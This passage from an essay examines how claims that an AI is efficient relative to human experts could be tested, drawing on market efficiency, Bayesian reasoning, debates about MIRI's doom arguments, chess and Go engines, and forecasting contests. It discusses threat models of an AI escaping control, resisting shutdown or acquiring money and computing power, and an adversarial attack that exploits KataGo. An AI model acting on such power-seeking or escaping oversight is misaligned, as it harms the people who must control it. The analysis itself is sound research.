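Economists have argued about a problem of this kind since 1970, when Eugene Fama drew attention to it in a review of research on market efficiency. The comparison is unusually direct because share prices are the closest large-scale example of epistemic efficiency.

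A market is efficient in the economists' sense if its prices fully reflect the available information. As Fama, in *My Life in Finance*, explains, this does not imply that price changes are completely random. It implies only that nobody can use past information to predict how returns will differ from what investors require as payment for waiting and for bearing risk. If *r* is the actual return on a share, *r*\* the required return and Φ the information available beforehand, then

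$$E[\,r - r^{*} \mid \Phi\,] = 0$$

This has the same form as the definition of epistemic efficiency, in which the expected gap between an agent's estimate and the truth is zero. But nobody can observe *r*\*. Economists have to calculate it from a theory of how markets ought to reward risk, so every test of market efficiency also tests that theory. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem.

Institutional Investor's *The great divide over market efficiency* illustrates it with the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market. Researchers have found evidence against the combination of this model and market efficiency, but the evidence doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose the model implies that a group of shares should return 9% a year, and they return 12% on average for decades. Either investors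 have been underpricing the shares, or the extra three points are a fair reward for some risk the model leaves out.

Believers in efficient markets have their own version of "secretly clever". If someone makes money month after month by selling options with a simple strategy, Arbital suggests suspecting that the strategy will occasionally lose enough to wipe out the gains. That suspicion is often sound, and people can check it, because the losses should arrive sooner or later. But a believer who saw hidden risk behind every successful strategy and never looked for the losses would make market efficiency immune to evidence.

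Epistemic efficiency is easier to test in an AI than in a stock market. We can check an AI's rainfall forecast against a rain gauge, but to judge whether a stock is priced correctly we need a theory of what its price should be. Econlib's *Eugene Fama* describes a financial test that is nearly as direct. During half-time in a soccer match, betting continues but play stops, so no new information arrives from the pitch. If the odds already reflect the first half, they shouldn't drift in a predictable direction during the break. Gamblers also get their result within the hour, so the odds need to include almost no compensation for waiting.

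Instrumental efficiency is more like the stock market, because the agent's goal plays the part of the required return. An observer who sees a strange action has to test beliefs about the agent's competence and its goal together. This joint test can still be informative. Campbell (2014), reviewing the work that won Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller the Nobel prize in economics, writes that Hansen came to see the joint-hypothesis problem as an opportunity as well. When a capable AI does something that looks stupid, either it is less competent than people thought or its goal differs from the one its makers intended, and the makers would want to know in either case.

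### What an error does to the odds

Popper's standard sorts theories into refuted and not yet refuted, but most evidence is too weak to refute a theory. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much weaker evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis against a rival. The odds before seeing the evidence are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is true.

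Suppose an observer gives odds of 4 to 1 that a particular AI is efficient relative to human experts, which is a probability of 80%. The experts study one of its decisions, say that it is a mistake and describe the loss it will cause. Then the loss occurs. Call this a confirmed error. An efficient agent might still produce one by bad luck, so let the probability be 0.01 if the AI is efficient, and 0.2 if it isn't. Then

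$$\frac{P(\text{efficient} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{not efficient} \mid \text{error})} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of about 17%. One confirmed error has taken the observer from fairly confident to fairly doubtful, and a second, independent error would lower the probability to about 1%. Evidence of this kind can therefore count against a claim of efficiency.

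The assumption is protected from refutation because no one checks how the AI's move turns out. When the AI moves, the experts know only that the move looks like a blunder. Efficient agents may make strange-looking moves as often as inefficient ones, since people often fail to follow a better player. Suppose the probability of a strange-looking move is 0.25 for both kinds of agent, and only the outcomes of those moves differ.

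| What the observer knows | Probability if efficient | Probability if not efficient | Resulting probability that the AI is efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move looked like a blunder, and nobody checked | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| It looked like a blunder, and it failed | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| It looked like a blunder, and it paid off | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without a check, the apparent blunder gives the observer no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%. A defender who assumes that the move was secretly clever mistakenly uses the bottom row without checking, and so becomes more confident each time the AI seems to fail. A critic who counts every odd-looking move as a failure makes the opposite mistake. In chess, an onlooker whose opinion of a strong engine rises after a surprising move can check that inference by seeing whether the engine does well in the rest of the game. In less tidy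 domains, the check has no end point unless the defender says when the benefit should appear.

Critics also have to defend the figure of 0.2, which is the probability of a confirmed error under the rival hypothesis. If a critic thinks an inefficient AI would commit a confirmed error only 2% of the time, the same error lowers the probability only to 67%. A critic who won't estimate how often an inefficient AI would fail can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

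### Kokotajlo and Randall

People on LessWrong argued at length about whether that demand on critics is part of what "falsifiable" means. The argument began under a post in which MIRI (2024) set out its communications strategy of telling policymakers bluntly that the world should stop developing frontier AI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained in the comments that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, and that this makes their theories appear unfalsifiable.

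Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who publishes forecasts of AI progress, replied that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. On this view, "X is unfalsifiable" means that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, so Y is equally unfalsifiable. Someone who rejects X on those grounds should admit to preferring Y for other reasons. Kokotajlo thought that MIRI's theories and the more hopeful ones made the same predictions about what would happen until it was nearly too late. He called this unfortunate for humanity but did not count it against the theories.

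Martin Randall answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he won't. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would falsify the second theory, but if he didn't, neither would be falsified. Kokotajlo responded that anyone who expects a return must assign some probability to it happening tomorrow, so each uneventful day is slight evidence against it, and enough such days would amount to a refutation.

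Randall thought they were using different definitions of "unfalsifiable", and illustrated the difference with theories about the colour of the sky. Looking up could contradict the theory that the sky is green, or the theory that it is not. It could not contradict a theory that allows both possibilities, although that theory makes different predictions from the other two. Kokotajlo objected that by this strict standard the main theories of cosmology are also unfalsifiable. They allow a tiny probability that random fluctuations will produce a brain with any possible experiences, so no experience contradicts them outright. Randall proposed treating "I am not such a brain" as a background assumption.

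Randall, like Barnett, used "unfalsifiable" in its ordinary sense, and in that sense the asymmetry is real. One example would prove the open-ended efficiency premise, but no number of uneventful years would strictly refute it, as with the prophecy of a return. Claims about what AI "can" do are similar. Randall cited an early MIRI essay's prediction that an AI can be charismatic, and noted that a charmless chatbot in 2025 would not have falsified it.

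But Kokotajlo is right about evidence. Any observation that favours X over Y by some factor counts against Y relative to X by the same factor, so if nothing seen so far bears on X, nothing seen so far supports Y over X. Bayes' rule also explains what is wrong with Randall's noncommittal theory of the sky. If the theory gives "green" and "not green" a probability of one half each, then a sky that isn't green favours a rival that predicted this with certainty by two to one. A vague theory becomes less probable relative to a rival that made a specific, correct prediction, but not relative to one that was equally vague.

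Another commenter used Bayes' rule against both MIRI and its critics. People at MIRI had apparently grown more confident over the years. If observations had made them more confident, other observations would have made them less confident, so the theory had always been open to evidence. The same reasoning applies in the example above, where a trial without a confirmed error raises the probability from 80% to about 83% only because a confirmed error would have lowered it to 17%. One reply correctly noted that people can also become more confident by reasoning, as when a mathematician finds a proof, but that confidence can't be better justified than the reasoning behind it.

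Barnett used "unfalsifiable" partly as a judgement about people. When Kokotajlo asked whether it applied to him too, Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo described his own views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. If the word applies to only one of two people with similar theories, it depends on what they have put on record.

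*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* has a similar ambiguity. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about what existing training methods produce, but support them with a dialogue between two aliens and stories about an invented company rather than evidence from existing models. If existing models could provide such evidence, the claims are testable, and the accurate complaint is that they lack support.

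Some evidence suggests that the two sides do agree about most of what anyone can currently observe. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts, but they did disagree about forecasts and about what causes what. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the state of the technology but disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but this pattern is what one would expect if Kokotajlo's account is right.

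### "Not yet"

Kokotajlo's answer about uneventful days works only for people who attach probabilities to dates. Suppose a defender is 80% sure that someone will eventually build an efficient AI. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance, if it is ever going to happen, that it happens by time *t*. If *t* arrives without such an AI, the defender's probability should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\,\bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)}{1 - 0.8\,F(t)}$$

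A defender who had expected a 50% chance by 2040, and saw nothing by then, should lower their confidence from 80% to about 67%. If there is still nothing by the date to which they had given a 90% chance, their confidence should be about 29%. But a defender who never states *F*, or who moves the whole schedule back whenever a date passes, can stay at 80% forever. Answering "not yet" is an excuse only if the defender's confidence doesn't fall as the dates pass.

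A defender could also make the claim falsifiable by stating a level of ability instead of a date. This may be the better remedy, since people can be right about what a technology will do and badly wrong about when. For instance, a defender could claim that an AI which outperforms the best experts on a named range of tasks will make no errors on those tasks that the experts can foresee. If such systems appeared and the experts could still predict some of their errors, the claim would be false, whatever the year.

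The timing of the evidence is a harder problem. MIRI's post explains that the organisation doesn't focus on demonstrating frightening abilities, partly because others are better placed to do so and partly because it thinks nobody could demonstrate the abilities that worry it most before it was too late to act. This could be true, even if it sounds like an excuse to a sceptic, because the most direct proof that an AI can defeat every human attempt to stop it would be for it to do so. That is a reason not to wait for such proof, but it doesn't show that MIRI's prediction is right or excuse anyone from looking for earlier signs. MIRI says it supports other people's efforts to demonstrate intermediate abilities.

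The more confident a defender is, the more evidence they should offer in advance. Barnett put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at under 20%, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused development. He objected that a model good enough to justify such confidence should also yield predictions that people could check beforehand. Someone who claims only that an efficient AI is possible and that builders should take precautions needs much less advance evidence.

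Late evidence is a problem for optimists too. Andreessen holds that AI will not develop a mind of its own and turn on people, and that people will continue to own and control it. By Popper's standard, this is a better claim than the one Andreessen attacks, because a single AI that escaped human control and tried to kill people would refute it. But if the AI succeeded, the refutation would come too late for anyone to use.

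## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The oldest reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that a belief in someone's intelligence predicts how things will end, even if it doesn't predict what the person will do on the way. Yudkowsky gave this reply in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's move, he could only look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both. He asked whether his belief that Kasparov was the better player was really just ignorance.

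He answered that the belief predicts the final position. Chess games can end in an enormous number of positions, and each is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G. Someone who thinks Kasparov is better assigns extra probability to the positions where Kasparov wins, and the larger they think the gap in skill is, the more they assign. The prediction is vague because it covers so many positions, but a huge number of others would still count against it.

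Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but you can predict before getting into the car that you will reach the airport. You would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of town. Yudkowsky says this prediction is justified only if the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city well enough to drive in it.

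### Surprising moves

Yudkowsky later named part of this idea after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about a mind much greater than his own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself.

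A commenter objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. In theory they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle concerns prediction without a machine's help, and it allows for some moves to be predictable. For example, when Deep Blue can take a queen without losing anything in return, a beginner can usually predict that it will.

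Unpredictability does not prove skill. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might search possibilities that people find hard to think about, and so surprise them despite being less competent. A player who picks moves by rolling dice will lose, even though the moves are unpredictable.

Arbital separates skill from unpredictability with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. The idea goes back to another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises*, in which the strong player is Kasparov.

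This is possible because you can't always recognise a losing move. Suppose that on each turn you assign a total probability of 3% to moves that you don't realise would lose the game. Deep Blue detects that they lose and avoids them. RandomBlue has a 3% chance of playing one on every turn, which makes it about 70% likely to play at least one in 40 moves. Your belief that Deep Blue will win therefore contains information that your forecasts of its individual moves don't. Because of that belief, you treat an unexpected move from Deep Blue as bad news, whereas one from RandomBlue is usually good news.

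### Twenty games

Chess players put numbers on differences in skill with the Elo rating system. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The formula doesn't use openings, style or anything else about the moves. For a 400-point advantage it gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, so the stronger player should score about 18 points from 20 games.

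Suppose the player believed to be stronger scores only 10 out of 20. If we ignore draws, a player with a 91% chance of winning each game would win exactly 10 out of 20 about three times in a million. Two equal players would split 20 games evenly about 18% of the time. The result is therefore about 64,000 times more likely if the players are equal. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the 400-point advantage 1,000 times more likely than equality should now think equality about 64 times more likely than the advantage.

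The same score says much less about a smaller claimed advantage:

| Claimed advantage | Expected score from 20 games | Probability of scoring exactly 10 | How many times likelier that score is between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 12.8 | 7.8% | 2.3 |
| 200 points | 15.2 | 0.76% | 23 |
| 400 points | 18.2 | 0.00027% | 64,000 |

A claim of overwhelming superiority is therefore easy to refute if the contest takes place, while refuting the claim that an AI will be only "somewhat better than people" would take many more games.

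The test is fair because the ratings come from earlier games. An advantage calculated from the same 20 games it was supposed to predict would fit any score. Real matches have also proved predictions wrong. Kasparov beat Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996, as a commenter on Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out, but lost the rematch a year later by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides. Anyone who had believed that Kasparov would beat every chess program could then see that they were wrong without understanding any of the moves.

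A favourite can win the match without being efficient, so the reply in *Belief in Intelligence* shows only that calling an agent highly intelligent is meaningful, not that nobody can foresee the agent's errors.

### The time machine at the chessboard

The comparison with a time machine makes the stronger claim, about individual moves. On Arbital, Yudkowsky used it to describe a paperclip maximiser. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) applies it to chess. Imagine a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will in fact lead to a win. Yudkowsky claims that a human master without a computer should have the same expectations about a modern chess program's next move as about the time machine's. Writing *m* for any legal move and *K* for what the master knows,

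$$P(\text{program plays } m \mid K) = P(\text{time machine plays } m \mid K)$$

The two will often play different moves, since the program can't see the future. But Yudkowsky argues that if the master could foresee a systematic difference between them, the master would have found a flaw in the program's play. Since people can no longer explain a modern program's moves by its bad habits, he thinks they can only explain a move by saying that the program made it because it leads to a win.

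This is slightly too strong. Often several moves are equally good, and a program may always play the same one. A master who has noticed that a program usually opens with the king's pawn can predict its first move without finding a mistake. The comparison only works for differences that affect the chance of winning.

Yudkowsky was writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, during its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals had criticised some of AlphaGo's moves in the opening games, which it won, and Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board. He published the post as AlphaGo was winning the third game. After it lost the fourth, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought that most of AlphaGo's stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but that a few really were stupid.

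AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Yudkowsky had said early on that a three-to-two result would surprise him most, so his prediction of the result held up well. But he misjudged the moves, because he went from thinking AlphaGo would probably win to thinking its apparent mistakes weren't mistakes. The belief that AlphaGo was the stronger player supported the first conclusion, but the second needed evidence about the mistakes themselves. He corrected this error within days.

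### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that predicting a result without the steps was anything special. One commenter asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?", and pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

The question is a good one, because physics often lets us predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. We know that a cup of coffee will cool to room temperature, although nobody can follow its molecules. So being able to predict where something will end up isn't enough to show that it is steering towards that place.

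RandomBlue suggests a difference between pinball and chess. If you know how likely the pinball is to bounce left or right at each bumper, you can work out where it will probably finish, and a random imitation using those probabilities would finish there too. In chess, such an imitation does much worse than the original, so to predict Kasparov's win you have to know that he is trying to win.

The ball and the driver also respond differently to obstacles. If someone puts a barrier above the hole, the ball stops against it. A driver who finds a road closed takes another, even if this means driving away from the airport for a while. Another commenter observed that gravity never takes water over a small rise to reach a longer drop on the far side.

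The share of possibilities that a predicted result covers also matters. A gas spreads through a room because almost every arrangement of its molecules is spread out, so predicting that it will spread covers nearly all the possibilities. If you are 99.9999% sure of a result that covers 99.9999% of the possibilities, you have learned nothing about where the system is heading. But only a tiny fraction of the routes through a city end at the airport, so a confident prediction that a driver will end up there is informative.

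The thermostat is a harder case. A commenter called Richard wrote that if he sets one to 20 °C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He thought this was true of all control systems and not mysterious, and that Kasparov and the driver were further examples.

Richard is right that the thermostat steers. It acts differently in different conditions and produces the same temperature, so it passes tests that the pinball fails. But it can deal with very few obstacles. Suppose the heater supplies at most 3 kilowatts, and the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. The thermostat can keep the room at 20 °C until the outside temperature falls below −10 °C. If someone opens a window and the heat loss doubles, the thermostat can do so only down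 to 5 °C outside, whereas a person in the room would close the window.

Steering is therefore a matter of degree. A highly intelligent agent should reach its goal from many starting points and despite obstacles that would stop a simpler system. Anyone can test a claim that an agent is highly intelligent by adding such obstacles.

The thermostat also has a dial, which shows its target before anyone reads the thermometer. If the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 14 °C, either the thermostat isn't working or the heater can't keep up. Without a dial, someone could say that the target was 14 °C, and could claim in the same way that any broken thermostat was working.

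### Reading the goal off the behaviour

AI researchers have studied this problem in connection with utility functions. Choosing the goal to fit the behaviour makes even a stone perfectly efficient at lying still, and Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed how to write a utility function of this kind for any behaviour whatsoever. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let π(*h*) be what the agent does after that history. Then define

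$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whatever the agent does, it earns the maximum score. Economists had found similar results. Zambrano (2005) proved that if an analyst sees only an agent's actions and knows nothing about its beliefs or what it stands to gain, any sequence of actions could come from an agent maximising utility under uncertainty.

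Shah accepted the efficiency premise that people shouldn't expect to notice incoherence in an agent much smarter than they are, because the agent could notice it too. He disputed the inference that such an agent must pursue goals in the way people usually imagine, and so be dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, broadly agreed with him in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), but found the issue more complicated. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales draws a related distinction between the conclusion that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility and the further claim that knowing this would help people predict its actions.

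If such a function counts as a goal, "a superintelligence will get what it wants" is no more informative than "a pinball will get what it wants".

A utility function constructed to fit whatever an agent did is useless for predicting what it will do next, which gives a way to exclude it. Suppose a chess player makes 40 moves and has about 30 to choose from each time. There are roughly 10⁵⁹ possible sequences, so specifying the one she played takes about 196 bits, whether you list the moves or describe a utility function that rewards exactly those moves. The description "she wants to checkmate her opponent" is far shorter and also helps predict her next game. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes the general point that everything maximises some utility function, but only some things are worth modelling as maximisers.

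Limiting what the utility function can depend on also helps. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting in which only the final state has any value. Suppose a driver could reach both the airport and the railway station from either your hotel or your office, but takes you to the airport from the hotel and to the station from the office. If only the destination counts, the driver can't have preferred the airport on both trips, or the station on both. The driver might not care where you end up, but then you had no reason to expect the airport in the first place. A defender could still claim that the driver's preferences are consistent by adding that destinations are worth different amounts on different days, so the defender has to say in advance what the goal may depend on.

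Katja Grace, who has studied the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, defends a connection between coherence and goals in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, when what matters is what is likely. A creature that twitches on the ground might want to make exactly those twitches, but few processes would produce a creature with that desire. AI systems are more likely to start with preferences about ordinary things, such as money or clicks, and become more consistent in pursuing them.

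Grace also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can excuse from behaviour that serves the agent's actual preferences. Her example is an AI assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you could have had for $5. If the assistant's decisions come from preferences for saving you money and getting you a better membership, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could claim that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

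This requires there to be a fact about what the assistant prefers, separate from what it does. Grace illustrates this with two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple is happy to sit there, while the second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but only the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over. So a claim about hidden preferences can have consequences that an outsider can check later. Grace adds that nobody knows how strongly such conflicts push an agent towards consistency, and that evolution hasn't made humans very consistent.

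There are a few ways to establish an AI's goal before judging the outcome. Its makers may have given it an objective, although training may have produced a different one. Researchers may be able to find its goals by examining its internal workings. Or observers can infer a goal from the AI's past behaviour, as Arbital suggests, and use it to predict what the AI will do in new circumstances. The past behaviour then establishes the goal, as the dial did, and only the new behaviour counts as a test. People dispute whether utility theory has predicted anything new in this way, but Shah's construction doesn't rule it out.

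### An agent with no record

Even with an AI's goal fixed, we can predict that it will succeed only if we have evidence that it has the necessary skill. Richard explained that people could expect Kasparov to beat Mr. G because Kasparov had a record of beating such players. The driver's friend may have no comparable figures, but has probably seen the driver find the way before. There is no such record for a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

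Evidence of ability in one domain may not apply in another. Yudkowsky describes the driver's knowledge of the city as a relation between driver and city, so an excellent driver may get lost somewhere else. Similarly, we can't tell from a program's chess rating whether it could run a business. A defender can argue that general ability will carry over, and evidence of this in existing systems would help. But the prediction that a superintelligence will succeed is then only as reliable as that argument, which Kasparov's victories don't support.

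Defining "superintelligence" as an AI that always succeeds gives no grounds for predicting that any actual AI will succeed, just as a definition can't establish the efficiency premise. Someone has to identify an AI in another way, such as by its scores on a set of tasks, and then predict how it will do in a future contest.

The reply in *Belief in Intelligence* fully succeeds when both the goal and the skill are established. We can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur at chess without foreseeing its moves, and a few losses would refute the prediction. If an AI has a known goal but no record, a defender can at most predict that it will succeed if it is as able as the defender thinks. Failure would then count against the supposed ability, as it does in the Elo example.

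Arguments for AI risk usually concern an AI whose final goal nobody knows, but some predictions about it are still possible. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They might recognise it as an efficient way to collect and distribute energy without knowing what the energy was for. Likewise, someone could predict that an AI will try to acquire money or computing power because these are useful for many goals. That prediction has content because it can be wrong. It also assumes that the AI cares about lasting effects on the world, since an AI that wanted only to twitch would have little use for money.

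The claim that humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence can also be refuted without knowing the AI's final goal. Like "Kasparov wins", it allows a vast number of possible endings but rules out many others, such as people noticing what the AI is doing and permanently switching it off. But because the claim is about a contest, it is justified only if the AI would oppose people and has the means to beat them.

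The claim "It will get what it wants" predicts no particular result until someone says what the AI wants. Suppose a company puts an AI in charge, and a defender of the claim predicts that the AI will do whatever best serves its goals. If the company goes bankrupt, the defender can say that the AI wanted bankruptcy. But if the defender had said beforehand that the AI wanted a profit and could make one within three years, the bankruptcy would show that at least one of those claims was probably wrong. The AI might still have wanted to ruin the company. If so, it should also try to ruin the next company it runs, even if the new owners have blocked the method it used before.

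## How a claim of relative efficiency could be tested and fail

In forecasting contests and board games, everyone agrees how to score the result before play begins, so nobody has to argue about the AI's goals. A defender can then claim specifically that AI system *A* is efficient relative to people *H* in domain *D*. For example, the claim might be that a particular weather model is efficient relative to a national weather service's forecasters at predicting tomorrow's rainfall.

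If the model is efficient relative to the forecasters, it makes no error that they could systematically predict, so they can't write down a rule today that will improve its predictions from tomorrow on. They may use any rule they can follow, such as "add two millimetres when the wind is from the west". A single rule that works reliably would refute the claim, but failed rules never quite prove it, since the forecasters may think of a better one next year.

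### A test for beliefs

One simple rule is to move the AI's forecast part of the way towards the humans' forecast. Testers could try it as follows:

1. The AI and the humans forecast the same questions from the same evidence.
2. Once the outcomes of a first batch are known, the testers calculate how far towards the human forecasts they should have moved.
3. They fix that fraction and apply it to a second batch.
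4. If the adjusted forecasts beat the AI's own by more than luck would explain, the AI is not efficient relative to these humans.

The second batch is essential because some adjustment will nearly always turn out to have helped in the first, even if the humans were guessing at random. The humans and the AI must have the same evidence because relative efficiency doesn't rule out humans correcting the AI with information it lacks.

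Let *e* be the outcome minus the AI's forecast, and *d* the human forecast minus the AI's. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Moving a fraction *w* of the way towards the humans changes the error from *e* to *e* − *wd*, so the average squared error becomes

$$E[(e - wd)^2] = E[e^2] - 2w\,E[ed] + w^2\,E[d^2]$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{E[ed]}{E[d^2]}, \qquad\text{which lowers the squared error by}\qquad \frac{E[ed]^2}{E[d^2]}$$

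If the AI is efficient, the humans can't use its disagreement with them to predict the direction of its error. Then E[*ed*] is zero, and so is the best weight *w*.

Suppose that E[*ed*] is 0.004 and E[*d*²] is 0.04, so the two forecasts typically differ by about 20 percentage points. The best weight on the human forecast is then 0.1. If the AI says 60% and the humans say 80%, the best compromise is 62%. The AI is therefore not efficient, but the compromise lowers its average squared error by only 0.0004. If *e* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, the error falls from 0.16 to 0.1596.

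An improvement this small is very hard to detect. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the estimated weight is about

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.04\,n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 0.1 to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance, *n* must be about 1,540. Even then, the testers would have only a 50% chance of detecting the effect, because their estimate is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it. An 80% chance would require about 3,140 questions. With 100 questions, the margin of error is ±0.39, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with the humans deserving more than a third of the weight. Failing to find an improvement is therefore weak evidence of efficiency unless the test was large.

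A weight of zero also wouldn't rule out other kinds of predictable error. The humans might improve the AI's forecasts about elections and worsen its forecasts about sport, with no benefit on average. Or a rule that doesn't use human forecasts might improve the AI's. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. They corrected this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, a figure they took from earlier research. The correction turns a forecast of 60% into about 67%, and it lowered the average squared error on 498 questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Before the correction, anyone who knew about the hedging could have predicted which way the forecasts would be wrong.

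### A test for actions

For actions, testers could let people override the AI's choices. They would first agree on how to score the result and on when an override is allowed, for instance when two of three experts say that the AI has made a mistake and name the same alternative. Each time this happens, a coin toss decides whether to use the alternative or let the AI's choice stand. Efficiency requires that the overrides do not help on average:

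$$E[U \mid \text{override}] \;\le\; E[U \mid \text{AI's choice stands}]$$

where *U* is the agreed score and both averages cover only the cases in which the experts objected. The coin toss keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise people might override mostly in positions that were already going well. This test needs many cases too. If overrides raised the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, testers would need about 4,800 cases in each group for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

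Chess players have tried informal versions of this since 1998, when Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. Their victory suggests that people could improve on a chess program's choices at the time. But the amateurs were comparing the advice of several programs, which may have helped them more than their own understanding of chess. A cleaner test would match a program against an identical copy on identical hardware, with a person allowed to override one of them. Today's best programs usually draw against each other from the normal starting position, so even a good override would rarely change the result. Testers could get more decisive games by starting from positions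 that favour one side.

The claim that the best Go programs are efficient relative to human experts has been proved wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit the program KataGo. It won 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. Amateurs beat this opponent at ordinary Go, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing them. KataGo often puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without using a computer. He could predict KataGo's mistake before it happened, which efficiency rules out. KataGo's developer then trained it on such positions, but Wang and colleagues trained their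 opponent further and won 47% of games against the new version. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later attack of the same type won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo was searching heavily. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without discovering the weakness, so winning ordinary games was poor evidence that the program had no predictable flaws.

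### Professionals against bots in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer. That is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 49.87% when the professionals gave it 50%.

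The summer gap is not statistically significant, since luck would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. But the published figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could be six points worse than the professionals or six points better. The spring contest's 99 questions gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and Metaculus warned readers not to confuse that result with a tie.

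Suppose that a much larger contest established an exact tie. This would actually refute the claim that the bots were efficient relative to the professionals, unless the two teams' forecasts were identical. The algebra is simplest with squared errors. The humans' error is *e* − *d*, so the AI's lead *L*, meaning the humans' average squared error minus the AI's, is

$$L = E[(e-d)^2] - E[e^2] = E[d^2] - 2\,E[ed]$$

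The best weight on the human forecasts is therefore

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{L}{E[d^2]}\right)$$

If the two sides are equally accurate, *L* is zero and the best weight is one half. The sides make different errors, which partly cancel when we average their forecasts. For *w* to be zero, the AI's lead must equal the average squared disagreement. If that is 0.04, as in the earlier example, the possibilities include these:

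| AI's lead over the humans | Best weight on the human forecasts | Reduction in squared error from using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.5 | 0.0100 |
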